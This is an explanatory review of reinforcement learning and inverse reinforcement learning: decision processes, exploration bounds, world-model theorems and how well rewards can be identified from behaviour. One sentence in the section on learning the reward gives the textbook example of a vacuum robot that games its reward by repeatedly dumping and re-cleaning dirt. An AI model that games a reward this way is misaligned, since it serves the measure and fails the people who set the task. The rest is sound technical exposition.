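# Inferring human values and the consequences of actions with reinforcement learning in complex environments

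## Rewards, consequences and the two learning problems

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns, largely by trial and error, which actions bring the most reward over time. The reward is a number that scores each step, and a programmer usually specifies it in advance. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead takes a record of someone's behaviour and estimates the reward that would explain it. A household robot or a route planner may need to learn both what its actions lead to and what the people it serves care about. How efficiently it can learn both depends on how the two problems are related, which is easiest to see in the field's standard notation.

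### The decision problem

Most of this work describes sequential choice as a Markov decision process (MDP). *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the subject from both economics and machine learning and uses the standard components. A *state* s is the situation at one moment, and an *action* a is something the decision maker can do in that state. The *transition model* p(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state s′, given the current state and action. "Markov" means that nothing earlier affects these probabilities, so the state has to include whatever in the past still matters. The *reward* r(s, a) measures how good a single step is by itself. A *policy* π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

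Some problems come in episodes with a fixed number of steps, the horizon H, and the total reward is a plain sum. Other problems never end, so each reward is multiplied by γ^t, where t is the number of steps until it arrives and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives in ten steps counts as about 3.5 now.

The *value function* V(s) is the total reward, discounted if need be, that the decision maker can expect from state s onward. Under the best policy it satisfies the Bellman equation, which bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

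V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ], where the sum runs over all next states s′.

The value of a situation is the reward for the next step plus the discounted average value of the situations that step may lead to, with the step chosen to make this sum as large as possible. The quantity in brackets is the value of one action, written Q(s, a), and the best policy takes the action with the highest Q. Since V appears on both sides, a computer can solve the equation by starting from any guess for V, computing the right side to get a better guess, and repeating. Each repetition multiplies the remaining error by at most γ.

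Take someone at home who wants to get to a café. Arriving is worth 10. A long path costs 2. A short path costs 1, plus 4 more if a gate on it is closed, which happens with probability q, and the walker finds out only at the gate. The trip is brief enough to ignore discounting (γ = 1). The long path is worth 10 − 2 = 8 whatever the gate does. On the short path the walker ends up with 9 if the gate is open and 5 if it is closed, so

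Q(home, short path) = 9(1 − q) + 5q = 9 − 4q.

At q = 0.1, the short path is worth 8.6, more than the long one. At q = 0.5, it is worth 7, less than the long one. The two are worth the same at q = 0.25. The walker's rewards for coffee, walking and detours are the same in every case, so the best choice changes only because the consequences of one action change.

### Reward, value function and human values

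The word "value" is confusing in this field. In the café problem, the reward for setting off down the short path is −1, a small loss. The value of being at home also counts the coffee at the end, so it is 8.6 when q = 0.1 and 8 when q = 0.5. Unlike the reward, a value function therefore already includes the consequences of actions.

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) represent human values, meaning what a person cares about, as a reward. Steinhardt and Evans, writing on the AI Alignment Forum, stress that nobody observes this reward directly, so researchers have to guess it from the actions in the data.

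Representing values this way is a debatable modelling choice. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, objects to defining values by preferences, meaning the options a person picks. In one of Sotala's examples, children get the treats on whichever tray they do not point at. Three-year-olds often point at the fuller tray even though they understand the rule, and it would be odd to conclude that they prefer fewer treats. Sotala adds that wanting and liking have distinct neural processes, and that a record of preferences alone does not explain how values change. Sotala instead proposes that human values are closer to the brain's value function than to its reward. On this account, values are concepts that cover situations in which a person has been rewarded before, and that the person now values for their own sake.

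These objections count against any method that takes choices at face value. They are less damaging to the idea of a reward, since a method can include a better account of how a three-year-old's reward leads them to point at one thing rather than another. But someone has to supply a correct account.

### From reward to behaviour and back

The café calculation went from reward to behaviour, which is the forward problem of finding a good policy given r. A learner can plan if it already has p, but otherwise it must learn from experience what its actions do.

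*Towards Sample-Efficiency and Generalization of Transfer and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a literature review, describes the inverse problem as determining the reward r from an agent's behaviour over time and a model of its environment. Rawat and Rust trace a forerunner to Kalman, who studied the question for linear control systems in 1964. Stuart Russell posed the problem in machine learning in 1998. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Russell characterised all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal in an MDP and derived three algorithms. Two require the whole policy, while the third needs only a finite set of trajectories, which are recorded sequences of states and actions. Because many rewards fit the same behaviour, Ng and Russell used a rule of thumb that favours rewards under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives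 by as much as possible.

The 1998 formulation of IRL took a model of the environment as given, and later work kept that assumption. Ramachandran and Amir, who introduced a Bayesian version of IRL in 2007, define the problem as learning the reward "given the dynamics of the system" and an expert's behaviour. The café example shows why the observer needs a model. Suppose an observer knows every number except the extra cost c of a closed gate, and sees the walker take the long path. The short path is worth 9 − qc, so the long path is the better choice only if qc is at least 1. From the same walk, an observer who puts q at 0.5 will conclude that c is at least 2, while one who puts q at 0.1 will conclude that c is at least 10.

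Strictly, the q that explains the walk is the one the walker believes in. Much work on reward inference assumes that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which economists call rational expectations.

Rawat and Rust call a method model-based if it needs an explicit transition model p and model-free if it does not. Q-learning, a standard model-free algorithm, keeps an estimate of Q(s, a) for every state and action. After each step, it moves the estimate a little towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimated value of the best action in the next state. The environment supplies that next state, so the algorithm doesn't need a formula for it. Inverse methods can use recorded transitions in the same way. They still depend on the consequences of actions, but through the data rather than a formula. Rawat and Rust also point out that model-free IRL still assumes rational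 expectations.

Assuming that the transition model p is known is more reasonable for some data than for others. Steinhardt and Evans accept the assumption for an expert parking a car, where a simulator can stand in for p. They reject it for YouTube videos and history books, where p is unknown and the data are not divided into states and actions.

### The softmax choice rule

People do not always take the best action, and if a method assumed that they did, a single lapse could rule out the correct reward. The usual remedy is the softmax choice rule, also called Boltzmann rationality, under which better actions are exponentially more likely:

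π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b)), where the sum runs over all available actions b.

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the probability of choosing the best action approaches 1. With q = 0.1, the short path's Q value is 0.6 higher, so a walker with β = 1 takes it about 65% of the time and a walker with β = 5 about 95%. For a given β, the probabilities depend only on the gaps between Q values. The rule is appealing largely because it makes large mistakes less likely than small ones.

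Researchers disagree about what the randomness represents. In the economic models that Rawat and Rust review, people always choose what is best for them, but what is best depends partly on passing influences that the observer cannot see. If these influences follow a Gumbel distribution, the result is exactly the softmax formula. Much of the machine-learning literature derives the same formula by adding a bonus for unpredictability to the reward. Both approaches replace the maximum in the Bellman equation with a smoothed version, because later choices will be noisy too. Ramachandran and Amir keep the ordinary Q, in effect treating departures from the best action as errors. The interpretation matters when someone does something surprising, because the observer must decide whether the person had a reason or made a mistake.

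### Why learn the reward, and from what

The reward in chess is easy to specify (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw), but few everyday tasks have such a simple reward. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of driving, where it is hard to write down exactly how to trade off the different things a driver wants. A plausible reward can also lead to unwanted behavior. In a textbook example, a programmer rewards a vacuum robot each time it cleans up dirt, and the best policy is to keep dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again.

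If a person can demonstrate a task, a learner can copy them. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, contrasts copying with IRL using routes that an expert provides through a city. Copying learns which action goes with which state, while IRL looks for the reward that best explains the routes. A learner that copied the walker's short path when q was 0.1 will keep taking it when q rises to 0.5, and get 7 when it could have got 8. A learner that has the walker's reward and knows the new q will switch paths. This advantage depends on recovering the right reward, and demonstrations from a single environment tend to make the reward hard to separate from that environment's peculiarities.

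Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) give that warning in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, where they also show that many kinds of feedback besides demonstrations can serve as evidence. A person can say which of two trajectories is better, correct the robot's trajectory, or hit an emergency stop. Larian and colleagues treat all of these as softmax choices. For a comparison, they use the formula above, with the total rewards of the two trajectories replacing the Q values. They treat a stop as choosing a trajectory in which the robot stays where it halted over the one it was about to complete. Evidence may also arise while a person and a robot work together. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), both receive the person's reward, but the robot does not know at first what that reward is.

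### Rich environments and three kinds of cost

The café example has one decision and one uncertain gate. Realistic environments are harder in several ways, first because they have many more states. If six continuous quantities describe a robot's situation and a programmer divides each into ten levels, there are a million states. Each additional quantity multiplies that number by ten.

Long horizons require more computation. Cutting the error of the repeated-substitution method tenfold takes up to 22 sweeps at γ = 0.9 and up to 230 at γ = 0.99. Long horizons also make the inverse problem harder. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach a goal on day 100. A program that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks will predict 99% of the actions correctly.

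Because outcomes depend on chance, trying an action once is not enough to learn its consequences, and even ten tries may not be. Suppose q is really 0.1, and a newcomer tries the short path ten times and treats the observed frequency as the true value of q. There is about a 7% chance that the gate will be closed on three or more of those days, and the newcomer will then wrongly settle on the long path.

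Hidden information lowers what even a perfect planner can achieve. If a sign at home showed whether the gate was open, the walker could take the short path on open days and the long path on closed ones, for an average of 9 − q. At q = 0.5 that is 8.5, compared with 8 without the sign. An observer who overlooks what the person could not see will also misread the person's behaviour. In another of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, someone walks to a café that has already closed, and a program that assumes the person knew it was closed infers that they wanted a walk.

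"Efficient" can refer here to the use of any of three different resources. One is *environment samples*, the steps a learner must take, or find in recorded data, to learn what actions do. Adams, Cody and Beling (2022) note in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that reinforcement learning often needs a great many samples. Early mistakes can also do harm when there are people in the environment.

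*Human data* are the demonstrations, comparisons and corrections that people must supply, and one item can be much more informative than another. In a small test problem with a budget of five queries, Larian and colleagues found that demonstrations narrowed down the reward the most, because each one implies that the chosen actions were at least as good as all the alternatives, while a comparison gives a single constraint. With unlimited queries, comparisons did better because they can also rank trajectories that no good demonstrator would produce.

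*Computation* is the work of solving the equations. One sweep of the Bellman equation takes on the order of |A||S|² operations, where |A| and |S| are the numbers of actions and states. For a million states and four actions, that is about four trillion operations, unless most transitions are impossible and the program can skip them. The inverse problem takes more computation, because the standard approach repeatedly proposes a reward, solves the whole MDP to find the behaviour it implies, and adjusts the reward. Neural networks that approximate the value function have made much larger problems tractable in practice, though Rawat and Rust note that there is no formal proof that they avoid the exponential growth in general.

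Engineers often train a policy through millions of steps in a simulator, which requires fewer samples from the real environment but more computation. But a simulator is itself a transition model, and Rawat and Rust warn that if it is a poor one, extensive training will not necessarily produce good behaviour, even with an accurate reward.

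## Theory of learning what actions lead to

When an environment has few enough states to list, theorists know quite precisely how much experience an agent needs to learn the consequences of its actions well enough to choose good ones. In larger environments, that amount depends on the environment's structure.

### A known reward and a list of states

In the simplest case, there are only S states and A actions, and the learner knows the reward but not the transition model p. It also has a simulator, called a generative model, that returns an independent random next state each time it is given a state and action. The obvious method, known as the plug-in approach, is to draw n next states for each of the SA state-action pairs, treat the observed frequencies as the true transition model, and solve the Bellman equation.

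Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, proved that a total on the order of

SA log(SA/δ) / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

samples is enough to estimate every Q(s, a) to within ε with probability 1 − δ, when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Every pair needs its own samples, which accounts for SA. The ε² is the usual cost of averaging, since halving an error takes four times as much data. The rest depends on 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of future steps that matter. A crude argument would give the fourth power. Values can be as large as 1/(1 − γ), so an average of n of them can be off by about that much divided by √n, and the error recurs over 1/(1 − γ) steps. A sharper argument saves one power, because the total reward of a whole run has limited variance and so the randomness cannot be at its worst on every step.

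For 1,000 states, four actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the formula without its logarithm gives 400 million samples. Raising γ to 0.99 with the same ε increases this to 400 billion. But the values can then be up to ten times larger, so keeping the same percentage accuracy takes 4 billion samples.

Azar and colleagues also claimed a matching lower bound, a proof that no method can do better. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, report gaps in that proof and supply a new one for learners that fix the number of samples per pair in advance. They also prove that the plug-in approach attains the rate at every meaningful accuracy, where earlier proofs covered only small ε or included extra logarithmic factors. This settles the rate for such learners up to a constant factor, but an enormous one. In the example above, with a 5% chance of failure allowed, the theorems guarantee success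 with about 8 trillion samples, and show only that no such learner can succeed in every environment with fewer than about 53,000. The formulas are therefore useful for predicting how the number of samples needed grows with the size of the problem, but nearly useless for deciding how many to collect.

### Optimism without a simulator

Without a simulator, a learner has to reach a state before it can try anything there, and acting at random may not get it there. For example, if there are twenty rooms in a row, each with one action that leads onward and one that leads back to the first room, a learner that chooses at random gets through all twenty without being sent back about once in a million attempts.

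The standard remedy is optimism under uncertainty, which means rating each action as highly as the data so far allow and acting on that rating. The newcomer in the café example found the gate closed three times in ten tries, estimated q at 0.3, and gave up on the short path, although it was really better. Suppose the newcomer instead subtracts a margin of 1/√n from the observed frequency after n tries. After ten tries the margin is 0.32, so the gate might still be open almost every day, and the newcomer keeps taking the short path until the estimate is more accurate. If q is really 0.5, the optimistic estimate rises above 0.25 after about 16 tries, and the newcomer switches to the long path, having lost about one unit per try. An optimistic choice either turns out well or provides data that correct the estimate. Published algorithms use somewhat larger margins to allow for unlucky runs.

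*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) reports that, for a known reward, a learner that explores deliberately can find a policy within ε of optimal in about SAH²/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithms, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps per episode. The dependence on S, A and ε is the same as with a simulator, so the learner loses little by having to reach each state through its own actions.

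### When the reward arrives later

All of this exploration relies on a known reward to direct the learner towards states where the reward might be high. A learner that is still finding out what people want has no known reward, or has one that people will revise after seeing the results. Exploring again after every revision would waste data. Jin and colleagues ask how much exploration would be enough for every reward at once. In what they call *reward-free exploration*, the learner first runs K episodes in which it sees states and actions but no rewards. After the interaction stops, someone reveals a reward, possibly chosen to be as hard for the learner as possible, and the learner must compute a near-optimal policy from the data it already has.

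Jin and colleagues' algorithm first learns how to reach every state. For each state s and step h, it sets a reward of 1 for being in s at step h and 0 otherwise. The best policy for this reward is the one most likely to be in s at step h, and any good algorithm for known rewards can find it approximately. They use an optimistic algorithm called EULER. They keep the policies EULER produces but change them to act at random on reaching s, so that every action there gets tried.

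The algorithm then collects its main dataset by repeatedly picking one of the stored policies at random and running it for an episode. It estimates p from the counts in this dataset. Given a reward function, a standard planner then computes a policy as if the estimate were exact. Planning can be repeated for any number of reward functions without collecting more data.

Some states are nearly impossible to reach, and no method can learn much about them. Jin and colleagues show that a learner can ignore them. They call a state *significant* at a given step if some policy reaches it at that step with probability at least ε/(2SH²). There are at most SH combinations of state and step, and reaching one can affect at most H units of reward, so all the insignificant ones together affect expected reward by at most SH × H × ε/(2SH²) = ε/2.

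The number of episodes this takes grows as H⁵S²A/ε², plus a term in S⁴AH⁷/ε, again ignoring logarithms. The second term, which Jin and colleagues treat as minor, is the larger of the two unless ε is below about 1/(S²H²), or one in a million for 100 states and ten steps. Jin and colleagues also prove that any method with this guarantee needs at least on the order of S²AH²/ε² episodes. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) has since raised this lower bound by a factor of H and found the same rate for a form of IRL. Preparing for every reward therefore takes about S times as many episodes as learning with a known reward.

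The extra factor arises because the learner has to get more of the transition model right when the reward is not yet known. With a known reward, the learner essentially needs one number for each action, the average value of the state it leads to. With an unknown reward, it needs the probability of every possible next state, because any of them may turn out to be the valuable one. Suppose an action leads to one of 100 states with equal probability, and a learner tries it 1,000 times. Each estimated probability will be off by about 0.3 percentage points. If a reward fixed beforehand is 1 for fifty of the states and 0 for the other fifty, most of these errors cancel, and the estimated average reward is off by about 0.016. But if someone looks at the data first and puts the reward on the states whose probabilities the learner has overestimated, the errors add up to about 0.125. Reducing the second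 error to the size of the first takes about 60 times as many tries, and this ratio grows in proportion to the number of states.

Jin and colleagues use the same idea to build their lower bound. They arrange the states in a tree with on the order of S decision points near the bottom. Each of the A actions at each decision point has its own unknown probabilities of leading to on the order of S end states. The learner therefore has about S²A probabilities to learn, any of which can matter under a suitable reward.

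People's values are not usually chosen by an adversary who has studied the robot's data. Jin and colleagues left open whether a reward that is fixed in advance but hidden would require less exploration. Later in 2020, *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and Singla) showed that it does. For N rewards fixed in advance, the amount of exploration needed grows as SA log N, so going from ten candidate rewards to a million multiplies it by only about six. The extra factor of S in Jin and colleagues' bound guards against rewards that depend on the data. This protection is sometimes warranted, because people who watch a robot misbehave and then adjust its reward make the reward depend on the data.

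The result means that a learner can gather experience about the consequences of its actions once and use it with whatever reward people later reveal. The result does not make the reward itself easier to learn. Jin and colleagues remark that learning the reward is typically not the statistical obstacle, because a learner that has visited every significant state often enough will also have seen the rewards there. This is true when the environment delivers the reward, but a learner that has to infer the reward from people cannot tell whether anyone likes a state by visiting it.

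Reward-free exploration also has a drawback that the formulas don't account for. The algorithm seeks out every significant state, including states that people would want it to avoid, because without a reward it has no information to distinguish them. This is harmless in a simulator, but a household robot that explored this way would eventually drop dishes.

### Large and continuous spaces

None of these rates is much help to a robot with a camera, for which S is astronomically large. The classic result on large problems concerns computation, and it gives the program more help than a real learner would get. Chow and Tsitsiklis (1989), in *The Complexity of Dynamic Programming*, consider problems in which n continuous quantities describe the state and m describe the action. They assume that the rewards and transition probabilities vary smoothly, in the sense that nearby points have similar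 values. The program can look up the exact probability density of any transition, so it has no need to estimate p from samples. What they count is the number of look-ups it needs to compute the optimal value function to within ε. In the worst case this grows at least as fast as

[1/((1 − γ)ε)]^(2n + m).

The exponent is 2n + m because a transition involves the present state, the next state and the action. For a robot with six continuous state variables (n = 6) and two continuous controls (m = 2), the exponent is 14, so halving the permitted error multiplies the work by about 16,000. Bellman called this exponential growth the curse of dimensionality.

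Chow and Tsitsiklis use an adversary in their proof. They divide the space of all transitions into small cubes and let the program make its look-ups. If it makes too few, many cubes remain unexamined. The adversary then alters the transition probabilities inside some of these cubes, adding a small pyramid of probability where costs are low and removing one where costs are high. Every answer the program received is still correct, so it must give the same output, but the true value function has moved by more than 2ε. The output is therefore wrong for at least one of the original and altered problems.

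This result establishes how hard it is to compute the value function V, but a robot needs only a good policy. Rawat and Rust point out that adding a constant to V everywhere leaves the best policy unchanged. Chow and Tsitsiklis originally asserted that finding a near-optimal policy is just as hard as computing V. In an erratum (2007), they concede that their short argument does not prove this, though they still think it is most likely true.

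One way around the bound is to change the problem slightly. In *Using Randomization to Break the Curse of Dimensionality*, Rust proves that randomised algorithms avoid the exponential growth for a class of problems with finitely many actions. These algorithms replace averages over a fine grid with averages over random points. The typical error of the random averages falls as one over the square root of the number of points, whatever the dimension. According to Rawat and Rust, how generally this approach applies is still debated.

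Most recent theory instead assumes some structure in the transitions. The best-studied case is the *linear MDP*, which Lazzati and colleagues define by

p(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a) · μ(s′) and r(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ.

Here φ(s, a) is a list of d features that the learner knows, while the weights μ and θ are unknown. In their version the weights may differ from step to step. The advantage of this structure is that, for any value function V at all, the average value of the next state is

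Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) = φ(s, a) · w, where w = Σ μ(s′) V(s′).

The learner can estimate the d numbers in w by ordinary regression on the transitions it has seen, and then predict the consequences of actions in states it has never visited. The amount of data it needs therefore doesn't depend on the number of states.

Reward-free exploration also works in linear MDPs. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) presents an algorithm that uses the learner's uncertainty as a temporary reward. Uncertainty is high for actions whose features are unlike those in the data so far, so the learner plans routes towards them, and the temporary reward fades as the data accumulate. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) cites a bound on the number of episodes needed with linear features that grows as d³H⁶/ε². Wagenmaker and colleagues improved the d³ to d² in 2022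 and proved that a learner needs d² in the worst case even if it knows the reward from the start. So in linear MDPs, receiving the reward only after exploring doesn't make the number of episodes grow faster with d. This is consistent with the factor of S for listed states, because describing a list of states as a linear MDP generally takes SA features, which makes d² larger than S²A.

All this rests on a strong assumption, that someone can supply features under which every transition probability is exactly linear. Nobody knows how to write down such features for a kitchen. Two other settings use weaker assumptions. In a *low-rank MDP*, the same formula holds, but the learner has to find the features itself from a given class of candidates. In a *block MDP*, the learner receives rich observations, such as camera images, and has to work out which of a small number of hidden states each one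 comes from. Each observation can come from only one hidden state. Jin and colleagues note that two methods from 2019, by Du and colleagues and by Misra and colleagues, thoroughly explore environments with rich observations, provided the learner can reach every hidden state with significant probability.

Practitioners mostly use neural networks without checking any such assumption. A natural test of a network's value function is its Bellman error, the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation. Rawat and Rust show that a small Bellman error guarantees little when γ is close to 1. At γ = 0.99, an estimate that is too high by 100 everywhere has a Bellman error of only 1. A uniform error does not affect decisions, but uneven errors can, and the guarantee is just as weak for them.

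### Where samples or computation run out

Suppose a learner makes no assumptions about p and assumes only that the optimal Q function is linear in d known features, which leaves just d numbers to find. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári proved in 2021 that, even with a simulator, any method that works for all such problems needs a number of samples that is exponential in d or in H, whichever is smaller. In a linear MDP the average next value is linear for any V, so a learner can start from poor estimates and improve them by regression. If only the *optimal* Q is linear, the regression is sound only once the estimates for later steps are already correct.

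Another lower bound shows that a learner can need many samples even when only the reward is unknown. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies how to find the best policy in a given class without assuming anything about the environment. The number of simulator samples needed is at least proportional to C/ε², where C measures how many different state–action pairs the policies in the class can reach at a single step of the least favourable deterministic environment. This holds even if the learner knows the transition model completely, because any of the C pairs might be the rewarding one and each query tests only one of them.

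Other problems need few samples but apparently too much computation to be practical. Kane, Liu, Lovett and Mahajan (2022) studied problems with a constant number of actions, deterministic transitions, and optimal V and Q functions that are both linear in known features. Earlier researchers had shown that a modest number of samples contains enough information to solve them. Kane and colleagues encoded logic puzzles as such problems, so that finding a good policy solves the puzzle. They concluded that no efficient algorithm exists unless NP = RP, which most complexity theorists consider very unlikely.

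Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024) obtained a similar separation for block MDPs, using an assumption from cryptography. They construct block MDPs in which reward-free exploration is computationally harder than the associated supervised learning problem of predicting an output from labelled examples. They also show that a learner with a perfect tool for the prediction problem still could not efficiently find a good policy for a given reward. In practice, this means that although neural networks are often very good at supervised prediction, further improvement will not necessarily make exploration easy.

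This problem does not arise when the states can be listed in a table. *Lower Bound On the Computational Complexity of Discounted Markov Decision Problems* proves that computing a near-optimal policy from a table of transition probabilities takes time at least proportional to S²A, which is about the size of the table. If the table stores cumulative probabilities instead, the lower bound falls to SA/ε. Zurek and Chen note that policy iteration, a standard method, solves the estimated problem exactly in a number of steps that grows roughly as SA/(1 − γ).

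### Worst cases and ordinary environments

A lower bound of this kind means that every method has some environment on which it needs at least that many samples or that much time. The proofs use unusual environments. In Jin and colleagues' construction, each important action can lead to about half of all the states with almost equal probability, and the learner has to detect tiny differences between those probabilities. Most actions in a kitchen lead to only a few next states. The factor of S in the construction comes from the number of possible outcomes of each action, so if each action had at most ten, the same argument would give a factor of about ten, however many states the kitchen had.

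Bounds that depend on a property of the environment can be more informative. For problems that never end and have no discounting, Zurek and Chen prove that the plug-in approach needs on the order of SAD/ε² samples, ignoring a logarithmic factor, where D is the longest expected time to get from one state to another under the best policy for doing so. By this measure, an environment where the learner can quickly undo any mistake is much easier to learn than one with long detours, even if both have the same number of states.

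The success of neural networks on huge problems is consistent with the exponential lower bounds. It is evidence that those problems have some helpful structure, but it does not show which structure or whether the next environment will share it. The guarantees of the positive theorems cover every environment that satisfies their assumptions, but real environments change over time and hide part of their state, and the guarantees then no longer hold.

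### Competence at many goals requires a model

These results show that learning p is enough to act well under any reward, but it might not be necessary. A model-free learner has no explicit transition model, and the café walker with one fixed set of preferences only needs to know whether q is above 0.25. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent competent at a wide enough range of goals cannot take this kind of shortcut. Anyone who can query such an agent can recover an approximate transition model from its choices alone.

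The agent in the theorem is a policy that takes a goal as an extra input. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then moving directly to another, or a choice between several such sequences. Its *depth* is the number of subgoals. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. Richens and colleagues assume that the environment is finite, its dynamics do not change, the agent sees its state fully, every state is reachable from every other, and there are at least two actions. They also assume that the agent's policy is deterministic.

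The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot can succeed in either of two ways. If it starts with a left turn, it succeeds when the gate is closed on at most k of its next 100 walks along the short path. If it starts with a right turn, it succeeds when the gate is closed on more than k of them. A competent robot picks the likelier option. With q = 0.1 it will turn right when k is 0 and left when k is 50, and the switch will come near k = 10, which reveals q. Repeating this for every state, action and next state gives the whole transition model, with an error of at most

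√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

for each probability p. For q = 0.1, goals of depth 101 and an agent that always does as well as possible, the bound is 0.042. If the agent achieves only half the best success rate, the bound rises to 0.06, and longer goals can bring it down again. But for an event with a probability of 0.001, the first of these agents has a bound of about 0.0045. An agent can therefore be competent in this sense and have no idea that a rare accident is possible.

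Richens and colleagues also prove that the conclusion fails for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Even if an agent is optimal for all such goals, its policy places no useful limits on the transition probabilities. They tested the recovery method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. Still, as the agents mastered deeper goals, the average error in the recovered probabilities shrank at about the predicted rate.

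One objection is that the goals in the proof are very close to questions about p. An agent that bets correctly on how often a gate will be closed obviously has information about how often it is closed. The theorem is less informative about a robot that cooks and cleans well, unless its abilities include something equivalent to these bets. Richens and colleagues reply in part that the proof needs only a small set of simple goals and that other sets would probably work too. They add that the theorem shows only that the policy encodes a model, which leaves open whether the agent uses it to plan.

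Two papers from 2026 relax the assumptions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) allows agents that act randomly and requires only that they do well on average over the test goals. Its error bound has one part that shrinks as goals get longer and another, proportional to the average shortfall, that does not. Under one natural choice of the constants, an agent with an average shortfall of 4% could still have an average error of about 0.06, however long the goals are. Nayebi also shows that the recovered model covers what would happen after each action, but not in general what would have happened on the same occasion if the agent had acted differently.

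*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) covers agents that act randomly, provided they achieve more than half of the best success rate. For deterministic agents, Cifuentes also proves a version that requires competence only at the much smaller set of goals offering two alternatives. The error in this version falls faster, as log n / n.

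Cifuentes and Nayebi seem to disagree about agents that cannot see the full state. Cifuentes proves that the transition model is still recoverable, while Nayebi argues that in general it is not, and that competence instead requires a memory that distinguishes histories with different prospects. Their conclusions differ because Cifuentes's goals refer to the true hidden states, so an agent may achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes acknowledges that if goals referred to observations instead, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying environment, and that the result might also fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers a related case in which nobody tells the agent which task or environment it faces. Whatever the agent knows about the world must then be in its memory of its own experience,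 since no one can extract a model by giving it one labelled goal after another.

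## What theory says behaviour can reveal about reward

A learner can discover every consequence of its actions by exploring, but it has to infer which consequences people want from what they do. The limits of this inference are easiest to see with unlimited data, when the observer knows exactly how often a person takes each action in each state. *Identification* is the question of whether such data would single out one reward. Usually more than one reward would fit, and the choice among them can matter a great deal when circumstances change.

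### From choices to long-run values

Suppose someone chooses by the softmax rule with a known β. Dividing the probability of one action by that of another cancels the sum in the formula, and taking logarithms leaves

log [π(a | s) / π(b | s)] = β [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)].

If a walker with β = 1 takes the long path to the café 73.1% of the time, the log-ratio is log(0.731/0.269) = 1, so the long path is worth 1 more to the walker than the short one. This is a difference in long-run value, and we can't tell from it how much comes from the paths themselves and how much from what they lead to.

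Two walkers have the usual rewards for coffee and for the long path. One dislikes mud, which lowers the short path's reward by 1.6, and thinks the gate is closed with probability q = 0.1. The short path is then worth 9 − 0.4 − 1.6 = 7. The other doesn't mind mud but puts q at 0.5, so the short path is worth 9 − 2 = 7. Both value the long path at 8 and take it with probability 0.731, so nobody could tell them apart by watching them, however long they watched.

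Suppose both walkers learn one morning, before setting off, that the gate is open. The short path is now worth 7.4 to the walker who dislikes mud, who takes it with probability 0.354, and 9 to the walker who distrusted the gate, who takes it with probability 0.731. An observer who had settled on the wrong explanation of a walker's behaviour would have predicted every earlier walk as well as anyone could, but would now predict 0.731 when the true probability is 0.354, or the reverse.

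An observer who knows what the walkers believe about the gate can work out the distaste, which is one reason economists often assume rational expectations. Sometimes the reward is easier to assume than the beliefs. Rawat and Rust mention a study of professional tennis that assumes the reward is winning the game and infers what players believe about their serves.

The observer also has to fix the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. Behaviour therefore reveals only the product of β and the rewards. Most of the results below assume that β is known.

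### Many rewards, one behaviour

Knowing the transition model is still not enough to determine the rewards when several are unknown. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) explain why with a counting argument in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. With |S| states and |A| actions, a reward consists of |S||A| numbers. The choice probabilities in each state add up to 1, so behaviour gives only |S|(|A| − 1) independent numbers. This leaves |S| degrees of freedom in the reward, one for each state.

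A short derivation shows which rewards fit. When later choices are noisy too, the smoothed value of a state is V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q(s, b)), and the softmax rule becomes log π(a | s) = β [Q(s, a) − V(s)]. Since Q is the reward plus the discounted average value of the next state, rearranging gives

r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

Cao and colleagues prove that putting any function V into this formula gives a reward under which the person would behave exactly as observed, with V as the value function. Behaviour in one environment therefore places no restriction on the values of states.

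Any two rewards that fit differ by *potential shaping*, which Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s).

The function h, called the potential, can be any function of the state. On average, the person's reward increases by h when they enter a state and decreases by the same amount when they leave, so these changes cancel over time. Only −h for the starting state remains, which no action can change.

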